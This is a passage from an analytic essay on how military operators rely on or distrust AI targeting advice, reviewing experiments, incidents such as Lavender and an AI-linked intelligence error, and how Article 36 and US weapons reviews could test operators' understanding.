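The cadets did pay attention to what they heard about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, whether it was a human or an AI. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response is the study's best evidence that military users act on information about a system, since test results are what a manual or briefing would give them. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so in signal detection terms the description could shift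 a cadet's threshold for accepting advice, not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

There are other reasons for caution. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The public answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar, and the cadets answered three years later. The design could detect errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the system gave no alert.

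### Labels on a video

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an August 2024 experiment in which 54 Australian trainee officers played a gunner covering a patrol from 500 metres away. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds in which a stranger appeared with a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainees clicked a mouse to shoot, but could do so only after a "positive identification of hostile intent". Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong.

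The labels had no significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 trainees. The labels again had no significant effect.

The object the stranger was holding mattered far more. In one clear scene, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance that participants would decide correctly about a uniformed person with a rifle, whether the label was right or wrong. Replacing the rifle with an oddly shaped camera reduced the chance to 32%.

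Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. This doesn't fit the result for the camera, where hesitation would have led to the correct decision. For the clear clips, they report 96% accuracy for holding fire and 69% for shooting. Those figures make more sense as the shares of decisions to hold fire and of shots that were correct. If so, about three shots in ten hit someone holding a camera or a phone. Correct labels should have helped with an object as unfamiliar as the camera, so the trainees may have been ignoring useful advice.

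The experiment was too small to show that labels have no effect. In the blurred version of the same scene, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. That difference was not statistically significant, and it would be odd for a wrong label to help. But a sample too small to distinguish a difference of 17 percentage points from chance could easily miss an effect that matters in war.

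The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels, because about half the labels were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. A system that is wrong one time in twenty would give them much less warning. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes only that people who are confident in what they can see may give AI little weight, and that researchers need to find out when this changes.

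### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest study of military users. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

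In a study reported by Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

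Comparing the two sources cannot rule out automation bias in the sense used here. If soldiers approved 80% of unjustified strikes when an officer recommended them and 70% when software did, they would trust the software less but still approve most of its bad recommendations. To find out whether soldiers accept too many recommendations, researchers need cases in which the evidence on the screen should lead a soldier to refuse.

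The same difficulty affects the finding of algorithm aversion. A soldier who becomes more cautious when software proposes a strike that would kill many civilians is making a mistake only if the strike is justified. Legal experts may disagree about whether it is, since that depends on proportionality.

This matters most for the result on explanations. According to the abstract, they promote "more thoughtful evaluations", but more detail might have reassured soldiers without helping them tell a good target from a bad one. An explanation improves judgement if it raises approval of sound recommendations without raising approval of unsound ones. Closing the gap between software and human officers is not enough to show this.

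The setting also limits what the study can show about combat. The project's web page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so a participant's mistake could not kill anyone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to avoid guilt. That motive is probably much weaker in a simulation.

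### Knowledge, training and explanations

These experiments give no clear answer on whether knowing more about AI makes people use it better. Horowitz and Kahn found the curve described above, but at West Point, Kahn and colleagues found that participants' AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The two results may be compatible, because Kahn and colleagues looked for a straight-line relationship in 870 rounds, which can easily miss a curve that rises and then flattens or falls.

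Training is a somewhat better explanation for why cadets, who learn about AI and high-stakes decisions, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But West Point also selects its students, who may have been more careful before they arrived. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. A better test would be to teach a randomly chosen half of a class about a system's known faults and then give everyone the same recommendations.

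Attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, yet the two groups responded very differently to bad advice. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey in which US officers rated their trust in hypothetical AI-enabled weapons and questioned the merits of working with them. Their answers may affect what an army buys, but they do not show whether the same officers would reject a bad target in practice.

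Confidence is an even worse guide to accuracy. In the Australian study, the group that saw blurred clips was less accurate than the group that saw clear ones (69% against 78%) but more confident in its decisions. Most participants were confident even when they were wrong. Because the groups consisted of different people, the blurring may not have caused the difference in confidence, but an army that judged these trainees by their confidence would still have preferred the less accurate group.

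Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found explanations were most effective when designed to make people engage critically with the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. The aircraft and video experiments used advice that was wrong about half the time, an error rate likely to keep people suspicious. A good targeting system would be wrong far less often, so its users may well be more trusting than the cadets were.

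### Patriot crews and the *Vincennes*

The best-known military examples of overreliance are the two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003, which destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the system's automated tracking and its check for friendly aircraft contributed to both. An error in the automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting to automated settings made those failures more likely. The crews relied on the system too much, but using the settings the army had taught them to use isn't necessarily a sign of personal bias.

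Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite mistake, too little trust in the system. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, and the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Wood, as noted earlier, blames overconfidence in Aegis for the same disaster. The ship's recorded data contradicted the crew, which gives Kahn and colleagues some support. But people who misread a display in a crisis have not necessarily decided to distrust it. Experts disagree about whether this well-documented incident shows too much trust or too little, so incidents for which most of the evidence is secret will be even harder to classify.

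### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report prepared with AI had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources. US intelligence had indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to intercept it during the war with Iran. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

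Many outlets carried the story, including the shipping site gCaptain in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). These accounts all rely on CNN's sources, so they are not independent confirmation. The most detailed, 环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), is from a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in embarrassing the US military. It adds that the operation involved military aircraft, that officers caught the mistake while rechecking the intelligence, and that US officials had not yet responded.

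If CNN's sources are right, someone relied on a chatbot's answer far more than they should have. The Straits Times says an analyst misidentified the cargo, while 环球时报 attributes the false judgement to the chatbot. If the analyst ignored evidence against the chatbot's answer, that would be automation bias. If the analyst had no other evidence, the fault lay in reporting a guess as intelligence.

A greater worry is that the people who later read the report may not have known that AI had produced the claim. According to 环球时报, officers discovered this only at the last check. If so, the people planning the operation could not have weighed the chatbot's known weaknesses. The incident is also a rare example of an error that people caught in time, though dangerously late.

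### The school in Minab

During the same war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no serious doubt that US forces used AI in the campaign, but that does not establish whether AI helped choose this target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote in March 2026 that with advanced AI tools, work that used to take hours or days could take seconds. His statement, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes, also included the assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

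According to a scholar writing for Georgia Tech (2026), the Washington Post reported that AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that they used Anthropic's Claude with the Maven system to find and prioritise targets. This does not show that either system proposed the school as a target.

The number of strikes doesn't show whether people checked the targets either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if fifty teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets weeks before the war.

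An investigator would need the history of that one target to blame AI for the strike. Software might have picked out the building in a recent image and an analyst might have accepted the suggestion without looking for signs of children, which would be overreliance. Or people might have put the building on a list years earlier, when it had a different use, and never updated the record. If software then passed the old record along more quickly, it would have left less time to notice the mistake, but it would not have made the mistake. Software might also have had no part in the decision. Cooper's assurance is compatible with all of these explanations, because a human could have made the final decision in each.

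### Lavender

The reports about Lavender give much more detail about how people used a system, but they also disagree more. They agree that the Israeli army had a system of this name and used it to process intelligence about people in Gaza. Sharma, writing in the Journal of Defence Studies, summarises the army's description of a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. An investigation in the NZ Herald describes a more powerful system, a machine-learning tool that scores people as possible militants.

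The most serious allegations come from +972 Magazine. Responsible Statecraft's summary of them, *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, says the Israeli army used Lavender to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input, and that personnel disregarded a false positive rate of 10%. If that rate means one in ten of the people selected was not a militant, the list would have included about 3,000 non-militants. The army replied that the reports exaggerated the role of its AI tools. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE states the principle behind that reply, that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

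That principle can be true even if the checks were poor. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites claims that people spent less than a minute on a target, and suggests automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue as the likely causes. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

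If commanders knew Lavender's error rate and accepted it, they had a fairly good predictive understanding of the system, and automation bias doesn't explain their decision. An operator who approved a name in twenty seconds because of orders would not have been showing a cognitive bias either. More training on how Lavender fails would have changed very little, since the problem would have been the threshold that commanders set and the time they allowed.

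The NZ Herald's investigation supports a different criticism. It describes officers who worried that the speed of machine learning concealed flaws. It also describes reports to senior leaders that did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Leaders who did not know that a claim was AI-generated could not have adjusted their trust in it.

### Where the experiments and the cases agree

Most of the experiments found people too suspicious of AI or indifferent to it, but the Patriot and Chinese ship cases, and some of the claims about Lavender, involve people who trusted it too much. One plausible explanation is that people resist a machine when they can check its answer. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft, and the Australian trainees could watch the person on the screen. Nobody could check the ship's cargo or Lavender's ratings by looking at a picture.

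The blurred Australian clips tested this idea. More participants reported that the labels affected them when the picture was poor, but their decisions did not change measurably. The explanation remains a guess, though a reasonable one, and it fits the earlier argument for giving operators evidence they can check.

The experiments also differed in telling participants when the advice came from an AI. The Israeli participants were more cautious because they knew. In the Chinese ship case and in the reports to Israeli leaders, that information seems to have been lost before it reached the decision-makers. People lose any protection that distrust of software gives them when the software's output reaches them under an analyst's name.

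Organisations influenced the cases in a way the experiments did not test. Participants had no quota of targets, no commander waiting and no standing practice of using the automatic setting. Kahn and colleagues recognise that an army's procedures could create overreliance even if no officer was biased, and they propose experiments on teams to study this.

### What neither can show

Nobody can tell from known disasters how often operators stop bad recommendations. Suppose an army carries out ten wrongful strikes that software recommended. Its operators might have caught 990 other errors or none, and the public would see the same ten strikes either way. The public learned of the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN.

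Algorithm aversion leaves even less evidence. When an operator wrongly rejects a real missile launcher, there may be no reason to review the decision unless the launcher fires. Errors of omission are just as hard to find, since there is no record of a warning the system never gave. Wartime scandals will therefore overrepresent overreliance relative to these other mistakes.

Researchers can count all these errors in an experiment because they know the right answers. But the error rates they measure apply to the mix of good and bad advice they chose, and nobody outside the armed forces knows the mix in a real operation. An operator who accepts 8% of wrong recommendations would let through 4 bad targets in 1,000 recommendations if 5% were wrong, and 40 if half were. This assumes the operator behaves the same way in both cases, which the research on very accurate systems gives good reason to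 doubt.

An experiment on single strikes also cannot measure the effect of having more targets. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack all of them, and that the work of finding targets used to impose some restraint. Software that supplies fifty targets a day removes that restraint. Their argument is theoretical, but if it is right, destruction would increase even if operators judged every recommendation correctly.

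Targeting software could record every rejection, so armed forces are better placed than anyone else to learn about errors caught before an attack. They would need to follow up on the records, because a rejection counts as a caught error only if someone later finds out what was at the site. During a war, staff have little reason to investigate a building that was not bombed.

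## How national review bodies could use the tests

The tests would be most useful before a weapon enters service, while an army can still change the weapon's design, training course or permitted uses. States that conduct legal reviews already have officials who examine weapons at that stage. Article 36 does not require them to test the people who will use a weapon, but it does not prevent them from asking for the results.

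### What a review involves

The treaty leaves most of the procedure open. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state can assign the review to a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. Even a commander in the field can conduct a review with a legal adviser. Whoever conducts the review has to know all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

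Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand the evidence, which may include training methods, test results, computer models and technical specifications. They usually rely on experts to explain it, and some of those experts may work for the company that built the system. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system properly, because the commander wouldn't have access to the necessary experts.

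The duty to review a weapon begins when a state first studies it. A review at that point can be brief, but development or purchase requires a closer one. If the weapon passes then, a shorter check may be enough before it enters service. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review, whatever the seller or another government has concluded.

Reviewers first ask whether Article 36 applies. They then look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, such as the ban on blinding lasers, and then for a general rule, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons. They can clear the weapon, refuse it or attach conditions. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders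 a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the right conditions. Buchan thinks reviews should both keep unlawful weapons out of service and guide commanders in this way, but proposes no test of whether commanders can apply the guidance.

### The United States, Britain and Australia

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Department policy | Article 36 | Article 36 |
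| Reviewers | Lawyers in the armed services | Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre | The defence department's legal branch |
| Scope | Weapons and weapon systems | Weapons, means and methods of warfare | Weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Timing | During acquisition, with an early and a final review for some autonomous weapons | During procurement, and again if use or capability changes | During acquisition, and throughout the life of autonomous weapons under a planned expansion |

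The difference in scope matters most for decision-support software, which is easier to describe as a means of warfare than as a weapon.

Australia's published guide allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". The results of operator tests would fit well among these considerations. Britain reviews foreign equipment even when the armed forces already using it have done their own review. Its manual also takes account of likely changes in the law. Buchan attributes this to the cost of developing a weapon that a new rule might soon restrict. British reviewers might therefore be interested in the instrument that the UN expert group is due to draft in 2027 and 2028.

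### The Pentagon's second review

The United States has an additional procedure for some autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

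Lawyers conducting the legal review ask whether international law permits the weapon's use. The senior officials also ask whether the weapon meets the Pentagon's own policy, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the policy, the weapon must also work against realistic countermeasures and stay within the area and time its commander intended. A lawful weapon can therefore fail the senior review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review, but not the legal review.

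Under the directive, trained operators must find the interface "readily understandable", and it should be clear to them which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Their training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. But the directive sets no standard for deciding whether they have understood any of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) made a similar complaint about the phrase "appropriate levels", because neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear which level is appropriate or who decides.

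According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. That is a good reason not to set one pass mark for every weapon, but it doesn't justify reviewing a particular weapon without one, because reviewers know what that weapon is for.

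Many weapons never reach the senior officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts several kinds of supervised defence, such as a ship's defence against missiles. Whether a weapon is exempt depends partly on how the armed forces plan to use it. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but that operators must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. With that restriction, the Altius is effectively semi-autonomous.

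The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it then searched for the tanks one by one. If it would, the senior officials might never ask whether the operators know how the swarm distinguishes those tanks from other vehicles.

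Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often it has used the procedure. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean that no weapon had qualified, or that every weapon that qualified had received a waiver.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. The update was still pending in late July, and the deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer text may already have replaced parts of the 2023 rules. In a June letter about the update, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire involving targeting recommendations as well as weapons.

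### The Coons bill

Three days after the presidential memorandum, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill to put much of this policy into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would require the Pentagon to develop and deploy AI in a way that promotes "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. The director of operational testing would have to ensure that trained operators can readily understand each interface, and that operators and commanders are trained on what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

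Before a system enters service, the bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify that its interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement and lawful use. "Demonstrated" is the most useful word in the bill, because it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate this without having operators use the system. But the bill sets no pass mark or minimum number of operators, so a well-rehearsed display by the supplier's best crew might satisfy the requirement.

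The bill defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", but not very helpfully. For weapons, Level 1 means little or no risk to life if the system fails, and Level 2 means moderate to high risk. These are levels of danger, and the bill does not specify what an operator must know or do at either level. For other AI, Level 2 covers systems that use certain protected personal data, or whose failure would severely affect the mission. A program that recommended the wrong houses as targets might fall outside Level 2 if its mistakes endangered civilians but not the mission.

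The review would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it should include decision-support software. But the exceptions include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a lawyer could argue that the same software is exempt. Each approval would last three years and cover substantially similar variants. The bill is weaker than the directive on one point, because the under secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review for a system sent to a real conflict.

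The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act, finished on 10 June, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee's text also calls for recording the data and logic behind target selection and collecting reports on failures and near misses. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Writing in the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law. The Pentagon had also asked to cut the operational test office's budget by two-thirds, although the bill would give that office much of the work.

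### Questions about control

*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by the campaign group Article 36, gives reviewers a more practical list of questions. Several concern the target profile, the sensor data that a weapon treats as a sign of a target. Reviewers would ask which military objects fit the profile, what else fits it, and what might make the match less reliable in different places.

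Review bodies would also ask whether the weapon's area and time of operation are limited enough for a commander to judge where force may land, and whether the situation could change before then. They would want to know what information the weapon can send back once it is active, whether that is enough for a commander to decide if it should continue, and whether the commander can still switch it off or change its settings. To answer these questions, they would need test data from realistic conditions and details of the command arrangements, as well as the weapon's specifications.

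The group does not specify how much control is enough. It expects the answers to affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter flight.

Many of these questions are about whether a commander *could* understand enough. Reviewers can answer them better by testing operators than by reading the manual and imagining a diligent commander. If fifteen of twenty soldiers who have taken the standard course cannot say what the weapon does near excavators, the weapon and its training do not give soldiers enough understanding, however good the manual is.

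The campaign group does not think reviews are enough by themselves. Reviewers check weapons against existing law, so the group wants states to adopt a new legal duty to keep meaningful human control. Without that duty, it argues, no specific legal rule would require reviewers to consider these questions.

Buchan focuses more on what reviewers can do under existing law. Like Boothby, Buchan is wary of good test results that nobody can explain. Buchan also warns of biased training data, systems that keep learning after the tests, and enemy deception.

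Buchan would therefore leave it to technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may have to restrict the system to defence or predictable surroundings, require direct human control at all times, or reject it. Human control helps only if the operator can tell when the system is wrong, so reviewers who require such control especially need operator tests.

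### A munition under review

Suppose an army wants to buy the hypothetical loitering munition, which often mistakes tracked excavators for armoured vehicles. A review using the tests could have four steps.

| Step | Who does the work | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Define the expected use | Military planners | Statement of expected use |
| Set the standard | Lawyers, testers and the commander who will answer for the strikes | Standard of understanding |
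| Test representative operators | Testers independent of the supplier | Operator test report |
| Decide | The review body | Review decision, with any conditions of use |

The planners write that artillery soldiers will use the munition after a five-day course, against armoured vehicles on open farmland, in clear daylight. They state the area and length of each flight. Reviewers should compare this statement with the army's maps and exercises, because later tests will cover only what is in it. For example, if the planners forget that farmers dig drains in the autumn, nobody will test whether the munition attacks excavators.

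The standard is set next, before anyone has seen a test result and can be tempted to adjust the standard to fit. Operators must forecast what share of strikes will hit armour on a given map, to within ten percentage points. They must name excavators and fog as dangers, call off wrong dives in the eight seconds available, and act before the munition flies behind a ridge that blocks the radio link. Someone in the unit must also be able to say how dust changes the classifier's scores. The commander and lawyers decide that no more than one strike in twenty may hit the wrong vehicle. The law sets no such limit, so they must defend their choice in writing.

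The testers then take twenty soldiers from the units that will receive the munition, put them through the standard course and test them in a simulator. The soldiers call off 90% of the dives at lorries but only 60% of those at excavators, which look more like tanks on the small screen. They also wrongly call off 10% of the dives at armour.

The testers combine these results with the munition's own error rates. If the munition met every vehicle on the farmland described earlier, with ten excavators at work, it would dive at about nine armoured vehicles, one lorry and three excavators. The operators would allow 8.1 of the dives at armour, 0.1 at lorries and 1.2 at excavators, so 1.3 of the 9.4 strikes, or 14%, would be wrong. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

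| Share of strikes that hit the wrong vehicle | Nobody can call off a dive | Tested operators can call off dives |
|---|---|---|
| Excavators present | 31% | 14% |
| No excavators | 10% | 1% |

Only the case with no excavators and a working link meets the limit of one in twenty. The link matters because the operator can do nothing behind the ridge, where the error rate returns to the figure in the left-hand column. In the simulator, only seven of the twenty soldiers turned the munition round in time.

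Seventeen of the twenty soldiers pass the forecasting test. With so small a sample, the true pass rate among all soldiers who take the course could be as low as about 66%, at 95% confidence. The army therefore cannot assume that everyone who finishes the course understands the munition.

The review body approves the munition with conditions. The army may launch it only in clear daylight, only if a drone has searched the area within the past hour and found no excavators, and only with operators who have passed the tests themselves. The army may not fly it where the terrain blocks the link. The army copies these conditions into the manual and the rules of engagement, in terms that a crew can check on the day. Buchan quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that a review can also require changes to a weapon's construction that make certain uses impossible. For example, software that rejects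 any route behind the ridge would be safer than a rule that a tired crew might forget.

Unconditional approval would be right only if the operators had met the standard in every situation in the planners' statement. If the army insisted on using the munition near building sites, the reviewers would have to refuse that use or send the design back. If the supplier then enlarged the picture of the target and operators called off 90% of the dives at excavators, the share of wrong strikes would fall to 4.7%, just inside the limit. The reviewers should still hesitate, because operators who expect mistakes in a test may catch fewer in ordinary service.

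The same army might want to use the classifier for decision support, with an analyst approving each target. The statement of expected use would then have to include how many targets an analyst handles in an hour. If the tests showed that analysts needed a minimum time for each target, the review decision could set one.

### Whether a review covers the user

A government lawyer might object that Article 36 covers weapons, not the people who use them. Buchan gives this objection some support, arguing that the treaty requires a legal assessment, not a technical, ethical or policy one. Training also varies between units and from year to year.

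But under the treaty, reviewers assess whether a weapon's "employment" would be unlawful, and they judge its normal or expected use. Unless a weapon runs entirely by itself after launch, that use includes an operator who can intervene. In the example, the share of wrong strikes on the same field was 31% or 14%, depending on whether someone could call off a dive. Reviewers can hardly judge the expected use without knowing which figure applies. Testing a sample of operators can provide evidence about a weapon's interface and training course without certifying the individuals, just as armies test-fire a few rifles to learn about the whole model.

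The objection is stronger against tests with no connection to an existing rule. A reviewer can ask whether operators can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, because the rules on indiscriminate attacks depend on that. It is harder to find a rule that requires operators to explain why a classifier gave a tank a score of 0.95. To require that explanation, a state would need a new legal duty, as the campaign group argues, or its own policy.

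### Whether decision-support software needs a review

The law is less settled for software that only recommends targets. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system because detecting a rocket and intercepting it are parts of one continuous process. A system like Lavender is different because people have to act on its output before an attack takes place.

Buchan still considers Lavender and the Gospel to be means of warfare, along with Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspects to their homes. Buchan relies on a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. These systems help people find enemy fighters and buildings, so they meet this definition even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not meet it. Klaudia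 Klonowska, whom Buchan cites, concludes that such targeting tools are at least methods of warfare, which would also require a review.

Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders that Where's Daddy? creates a clear risk of excessive civilian harm because it leads to attacks on homes. Reviewers would also require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack.

This is a sensible reading of the treaty, but "direct impact" is hard to apply to general-purpose software. An army might buy a chatbot like the one in the Chinese ship incident to summarise emails, and nobody would review it as a means of warfare. A state could instead review each use of a product, and allow software to contribute to a target file only after reviewing it for that purpose.

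The problem is bigger in the United States, where legal reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation limited the term "weapon system" to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Directive 3000.09 also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A program that recommends targets could therefore fall outside both the legal reviews and the directive's review, although the Pentagon could still examine it under other policies.

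CSIS wants the directive to cover software that commands weapons because, it argues, the software increasingly makes the lethal decision. Its proposed definition applies to any agent capable of "selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". That would include a program that directs a swarm by itself. It would not include a program that waits for an analyst to click "approve", so most of the decision-support systems in this debate would still be excluded.

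The classification matters less for operator tests than for legal duties. Users of the software have a duty to verify targets however it is classified, and an army that wants them to meet that duty has a reason to find out whether they can. A state could require the same four documents for targeting software as a matter of policy, without first settling what Article 36 means.

### Secret reviews and missing ones

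States usually keep their reviews secret, and Buchan accepts that they have legitimate security reasons for doing so. But secrecy makes it hard to know whether a review was thorough or took place at all. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

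A state could publish its test method without publishing the results. An enemy who learned that a munition confuses excavators with tanks could exploit that weakness, but would gain little from knowing that the army tests twenty operators and requires a certain score. Australia has published its review guide, and France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures.

Lawmakers can see more in private. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review. According to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the law also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier reporting requirement. A legislative committee could ask for the operator test report, which non-lawyers can question more easily than a legal opinion.

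Secrecy is a bigger problem when the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. A separate test office helps, provided it has enough staff and the project's managers cannot choose the operators for the tests. The proposed cut to the Pentagon's test office would weaken this safeguard.

Many states don't review new weapons at all. Buchan cites a 2019 article that counted fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, far fewer than the number of parties to the Protocol. Buchan argues that even states outside the Protocol must check a weapon before fielding it, because they have a duty to ensure respect for the law of war. Lawyers may accept that argument, but a small defence ministry would still need testers to carry out the review.

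Allies could share some of the testing. A munition should perform much the same whoever launches it, if the terrain and targets are similar, so one state could pass its trial results to another. Results for operators transfer less well, because soldiers, languages and training courses differ, but operator tests are cheaper to run. A small army that could not afford hundreds of test flights might still manage to put twenty soldiers in a simulator for a week. Each state would still have to reach its own legal conclusion.

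### What suppliers keep back

Reviewers can run the tests without the training data or the classifier's weights, which a supplier may withhold as trade secrets. To find out whether an operator can predict the classifier's answers, they need only new pictures, the classifier's answer to each one, and permission to choose the pictures themselves. A supplier that chose the pictures could leave out difficult cases, such as excavators.

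Missing data does more harm when reviewers have to decide what to test. A tester who knows that most of the tanks in the training pictures were raising dust will think of testing the system with a combine harvester on dry ground. Without that information, testers may never think of it, and then dust will appear in neither the test report nor the operators' training.

The best time to ask for the data is before the army signs the contract, when the supplier could still lose the sale. If the supplier refuses, Buchan's approach suggests that the missing data should count against the system, since the experts have not satisfied the reviewers. The review body could restrict use of the munition to the conditions its own testers had covered, which would give a supplier with a good product a strong incentive to share the data.

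## Weapons that change after approval

The review body in that example approved one version of the munition for one kind of farmland, and both are likely to change before long. The enemy may adopt new camouflage, the supplier may send out an update, or the software may adapt to conditions in the field. Any of these changes can make an operator's knowledge outdated while the approval stays in force.

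### The same model in a new environment

A classifier whose weights no longer change always gives the same answer to the same picture, but its results can still get worse because the pictures it receives change. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper for the Asser Institute, Kwik (2025) names changes of season and enemies who adapt as causes. Some enemies will design inputs to fool a particular classifier. They have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while the defender has to know about a weakness before fixing it.

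On the farmland with ten armoured vehicles and fifty lorries, about one of the munition's ten strikes would hit a lorry. Suppose the enemy then finds a net that halves the classifier's success with armour. The munition now attacks only 4.5 armoured vehicles on average, but it still attacks one lorry because the classifier treats lorries as it did before. This makes 18% of its strikes wrong, while an operator who hasn't heard about the nets will still forecast 10%.

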